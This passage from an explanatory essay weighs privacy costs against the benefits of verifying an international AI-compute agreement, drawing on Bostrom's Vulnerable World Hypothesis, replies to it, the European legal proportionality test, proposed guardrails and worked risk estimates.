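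Monitoring could also concentrate power in a few countries. Hobson and Corry (2023) warn in *Existential security* that measures taken in the name of humanity may end up serving a global security elite and the countries that are already powerful. They were writing about existential risks in general, but the MIRI draft gives the United States and China vetoes, which is an obvious reason for other countries to worry. Hobson and Corry also distinguish a threat, which is direct and close, from a risk, which may be distant and uncertain. Emergency powers against a particular threat have a natural limit, but there is always another risk to guard against. An inspection after a suspicious reading responds to a threat, while permanent surveillance of everyone who understands AI guards against a risk.

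### Bostrom's case for surveillance

The argument that a large enough danger can justify surveillance is older than the debate about AI chips. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

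His main example is an imaginary history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A ban on nuclear physics would only delay the discovery, and nobody could remove all the glass and metal from the world. If even one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, the world would have about 8,000 such people. Threats of punishment wouldn't deter them, so the police would have to stop every one of them in advance.

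Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states can't reliably prevent crimes, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people have widely varying motives. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade.

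In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what reliably preventing catastrophe might require. Everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI examines the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

Bostrom says that the hypothesis gives a reason for more surveillance, and that the reason is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. He leaves open whether other considerations outweigh it, and he does not recommend building the surveillance system. He warns that a system kept on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government would only have to switch it on. He also worries that a danger could appear within days, while the system would take years to build.

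Bostrom's argument supports monitoring AI chips better than it supports watching people. If dangerous AI needs thousands of expensive chips, it is less like the homemade nuclear bombs in his imaginary history than like a real one, which needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Governments can watch the scarce material and leave most people alone. Bostrom suggests something similar for biology, where a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that fewer people would need their own machines. Renting AI chips from monitored cloud companies would work the same way. But if algorithms improved until a home computer could train a catastrophically dangerous model, the world would be much closer to Bostrom's imaginary history, and his argument would become a reason to monitor homes.

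Monitoring citizens would also do little to stop governments that have strong reasons to build a dangerous technology themselves. Bostrom thinks solving that problem requires effective global governance, and that stronger control at home might even make conflict between states worse.

#### Replies to Bostrom

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, accepts much of this but adds two points. The first is that researchers should map possible technologies and find the dangerous ones in advance, instead of treating invention as a blind draw from an urn. If such a map showed which kinds of AI training led to dangerous abilities, inspectors could monitor only those. The MIRI draft relies on the size of a training run partly because nobody yet knows where the danger begins.

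Ćirković's second addition is that the number of people who want to destroy civilisation can change. He argues that totalitarian rule produces some of them, so expanded surveillance could increase the danger it is meant to prevent. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards kill her father and later invites aliens to invade the Earth.

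The effect is plausible, although a character in a novel is weak evidence for it. It would have to be large to reverse Bostrom's conclusion. If surveillance stopped 99 per cent of 8,000 would-be attackers, 80 would remain. If it also doubled the number of would-be attackers, 160 would remain, still far fewer than 8,000. If it stopped only half of them, doubling their number would cancel the entire benefit. Ćirković's point therefore matters most for surveillance that is both oppressive and unreliable, which might include questioning thousands of engineers with poor lie detectors.

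*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe. This is a reasonable objection to the story about bombs, where somebody has to want the destruction, but it is less relevant to AI, because a company could cause a catastrophe by accident while trying to build a profitable product. Scher and colleagues say that even developers who fear superintelligence continue because they expect others to build it anyway.

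### The legal test of proportionality

Scher and colleagues call their measures "proportionate to the risks". In everyday language, that means only that the measures are no more severe than the danger warrants. Many courts, particularly in Europe, use a more demanding test when a government restricts a right. They ask whether the measure helps achieve a legitimate aim (suitability), whether a less intrusive measure would work as well (necessity), and whether the benefit justifies the harm to the people affected (balance).

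In 2014, the European Union's highest court used this test to strike down a law that made phone and internet companies keep records of who had contacted whom, when and from where. The court agreed that the records could help fight serious crime, but found that the law went further than strictly necessary because it covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no connection to any crime.

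A year-long archive of users' conversations, kept so that a verifier could re-run some of them, would pass the suitability part of the same test because it would help catch false declarations. It would probably fail the necessity part, because a daily random sample would catch most of the same cheating with far fewer records.

The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the first two questions, which are whether a measure works and whether a milder one would work just as well. A higher risk can't justify a measure that fails either test. The risk matters only in the final balance, and even there it doesn't always outweigh the costs. European human rights law allows no exception to the ban on torture, for example, so a state couldn't torture an engineer to find out what a data centre was training, however great the danger.

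The test has limits here. Judges usually have some evidence of how often a crime occurs, but experts disagree widely about the risk from AI, and a government might keep its best evidence secret. American courts also judge searches by different constitutional standards. Negotiators could still use the test without a court by requiring whoever proposes a stricter method to show what it would catch that a milder one would miss.

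### Guardrails

Governments could reduce some of the costs by building limits into the agreement. No single limit covers them all.

A narrow scope protects people who have nothing to do with advanced AI. The agreement could forbid inspectors from using what they learn for tax collection, immigration control or ordinary police work. Baker and colleagues say that leaving small workloads alone could be seen as an advantage, because it limits government overreach. They also admit that a small deployment of a very capable model might be dangerous.

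Compute thresholds express the same idea in numbers, and mainly protect the privacy of people with little hardware. How low the threshold must be depends on the rule's purpose. Scher and Thiergart note that whoever has the most computing power will probably continue to have the most capable models. If a rule covered only the most capable models at any given time, inspectors could concentrate on the largest operators, perhaps only the world's 50 largest data centres. A rule against any model above a fixed level of ability would have to cover progressively smaller operators each year.

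Requiring several parties to consent before enforcement reduces the danger that one government, or a thief with its keys, will shut down another country's chips. If each of three parties independently had a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that all three were corrupt would be about 1 in 8,000. The drawback is delay and deadlock. If each party approved a justified shutdown 80 per cent of the time, all three would approve it only about half the time. Requiring consent for enforcement also doesn't prevent leaks. For that, the agreement would need a similar rule about who may read the data, which Bostrom suggests for surveillance in general.

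Expiry dates make it harder for governments to keep powers they no longer need. The MIRI draft has no fixed end date. Scher and colleagues would lift its restrictions when AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, and suggest conditions such as a research field with years of success in solving alignment problems (making AI systems reliably do what people intend). That avoids ending the agreement too early, but officials who benefited from the powers might always find another reason to wait. A compromise would keep the limits on training until the danger had passed, but have the most intrusive powers, such as interviews with researchers, expire every two years unless the parties renewed them. But a state could use each renewal to demand concessions.

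Auditing the verifier reduces leaks and misuse by inspectors. Experts from both sides could examine each monitoring device before it is installed, as Baker and colleagues recommend for network taps and sensors. Independent auditors could later check a record of every file inspectors opened and every question they asked. Because the auditors would also see some secrets, they should be few in number and report to more than one government.

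Each of these limits could also make an agreement more acceptable. If an expiry date and an audit raised the strict method's chance of acceptance from 0.4 to 0.55, and detection stayed at 95 per cent, its combined score would rise from 0.38 to 0.52, above the mild method's 0.48.

### If the risk is high, low or unknown

The available estimates of the risk are opinions, not measurements, and they don't all describe the same event. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in 2023 put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20 per cent, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has given a range of 10 to 25 per cent for something going catastrophically wrong. In a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at top AI conferences, a minority, 38 per cent, put the chance of an extremely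 bad outcome at 10 per cent or more, assuming that somebody builds AI that can outperform humans at every task.

None of these figures tells a government how much risk monitoring would remove. To see how much the estimate matters, suppose that the strict method itself adds half a percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, perhaps because it could start a war or help a dictator to take power permanently. Suppose also that governments would accept either method, and that s is still 0.5:

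| Chance of catastrophe without an agreement | Net fall in risk if the strict method replaces one mild method | Net fall in risk if it joins three mild methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.33 points | −0.47 points |
| 5% | 0.38 points | −0.35 points |
| 10% | 1.25 points | −0.20 points |
| 20% | 3.00 points | 0.11 points |

A minus sign means the strict method makes the world more dangerous. Replacing a single mild method with the strict one is worthwhile if the original risk is above about 3 per cent, but adding the strict method to three mild ones is worthwhile only above about 16 per cent. Bengio's estimate would justify the strict method in both cases, while an estimate of 10 per cent would justify it only in the first. Scher and Thiergart's claim is therefore a much stronger argument for the first few methods than for the last one.

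People who think the risk is high have good reason to accept serious losses of privacy. But they should still ask whether a stricter method would catch violations that other methods miss, and whether it would mean losing the agreement.

Even readers who put the risk at 1 per cent could support some monitoring. A mild method that detected 60 per cent of violations would lower the risk by 0.3 points, which would save 24 million lives on average if the catastrophe killed everyone. Chip counts and whistleblower programmes could easily be worth their costs at that level. Monitoring might also replace cruder rules. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how foreign buyers used their chips, it might not need export bans that also stop harmless uses. For readers who think the risk is close to zero, the ordinary costs to privacy and business would decide the matter.

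Many people don't know how large the risk is, which is different from believing that it is small. Someone who thinks 1 per cent and 20 per cent are equally likely has an average estimate of 10.5 per cent, and should generally act much like someone who is sure of that figure. But new evidence could change the uncertain person's estimate, so it makes sense to start with measures that governments can easily reverse. A government can delete a register of chips or remove a power meter, but it can't undo the leak of a model or of a military secret to a foreign intelligence agency.

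Research into more private methods is also sensible, even for people who expect never to need them. Baker and colleagues think that an AI-enabled terrorist attack or a near miss could persuade rival governments to cooperate quickly, as the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 did. If the sealed recorders and trusted clusters weren't ready by then, the hurried agreement would probably be more intrusive.
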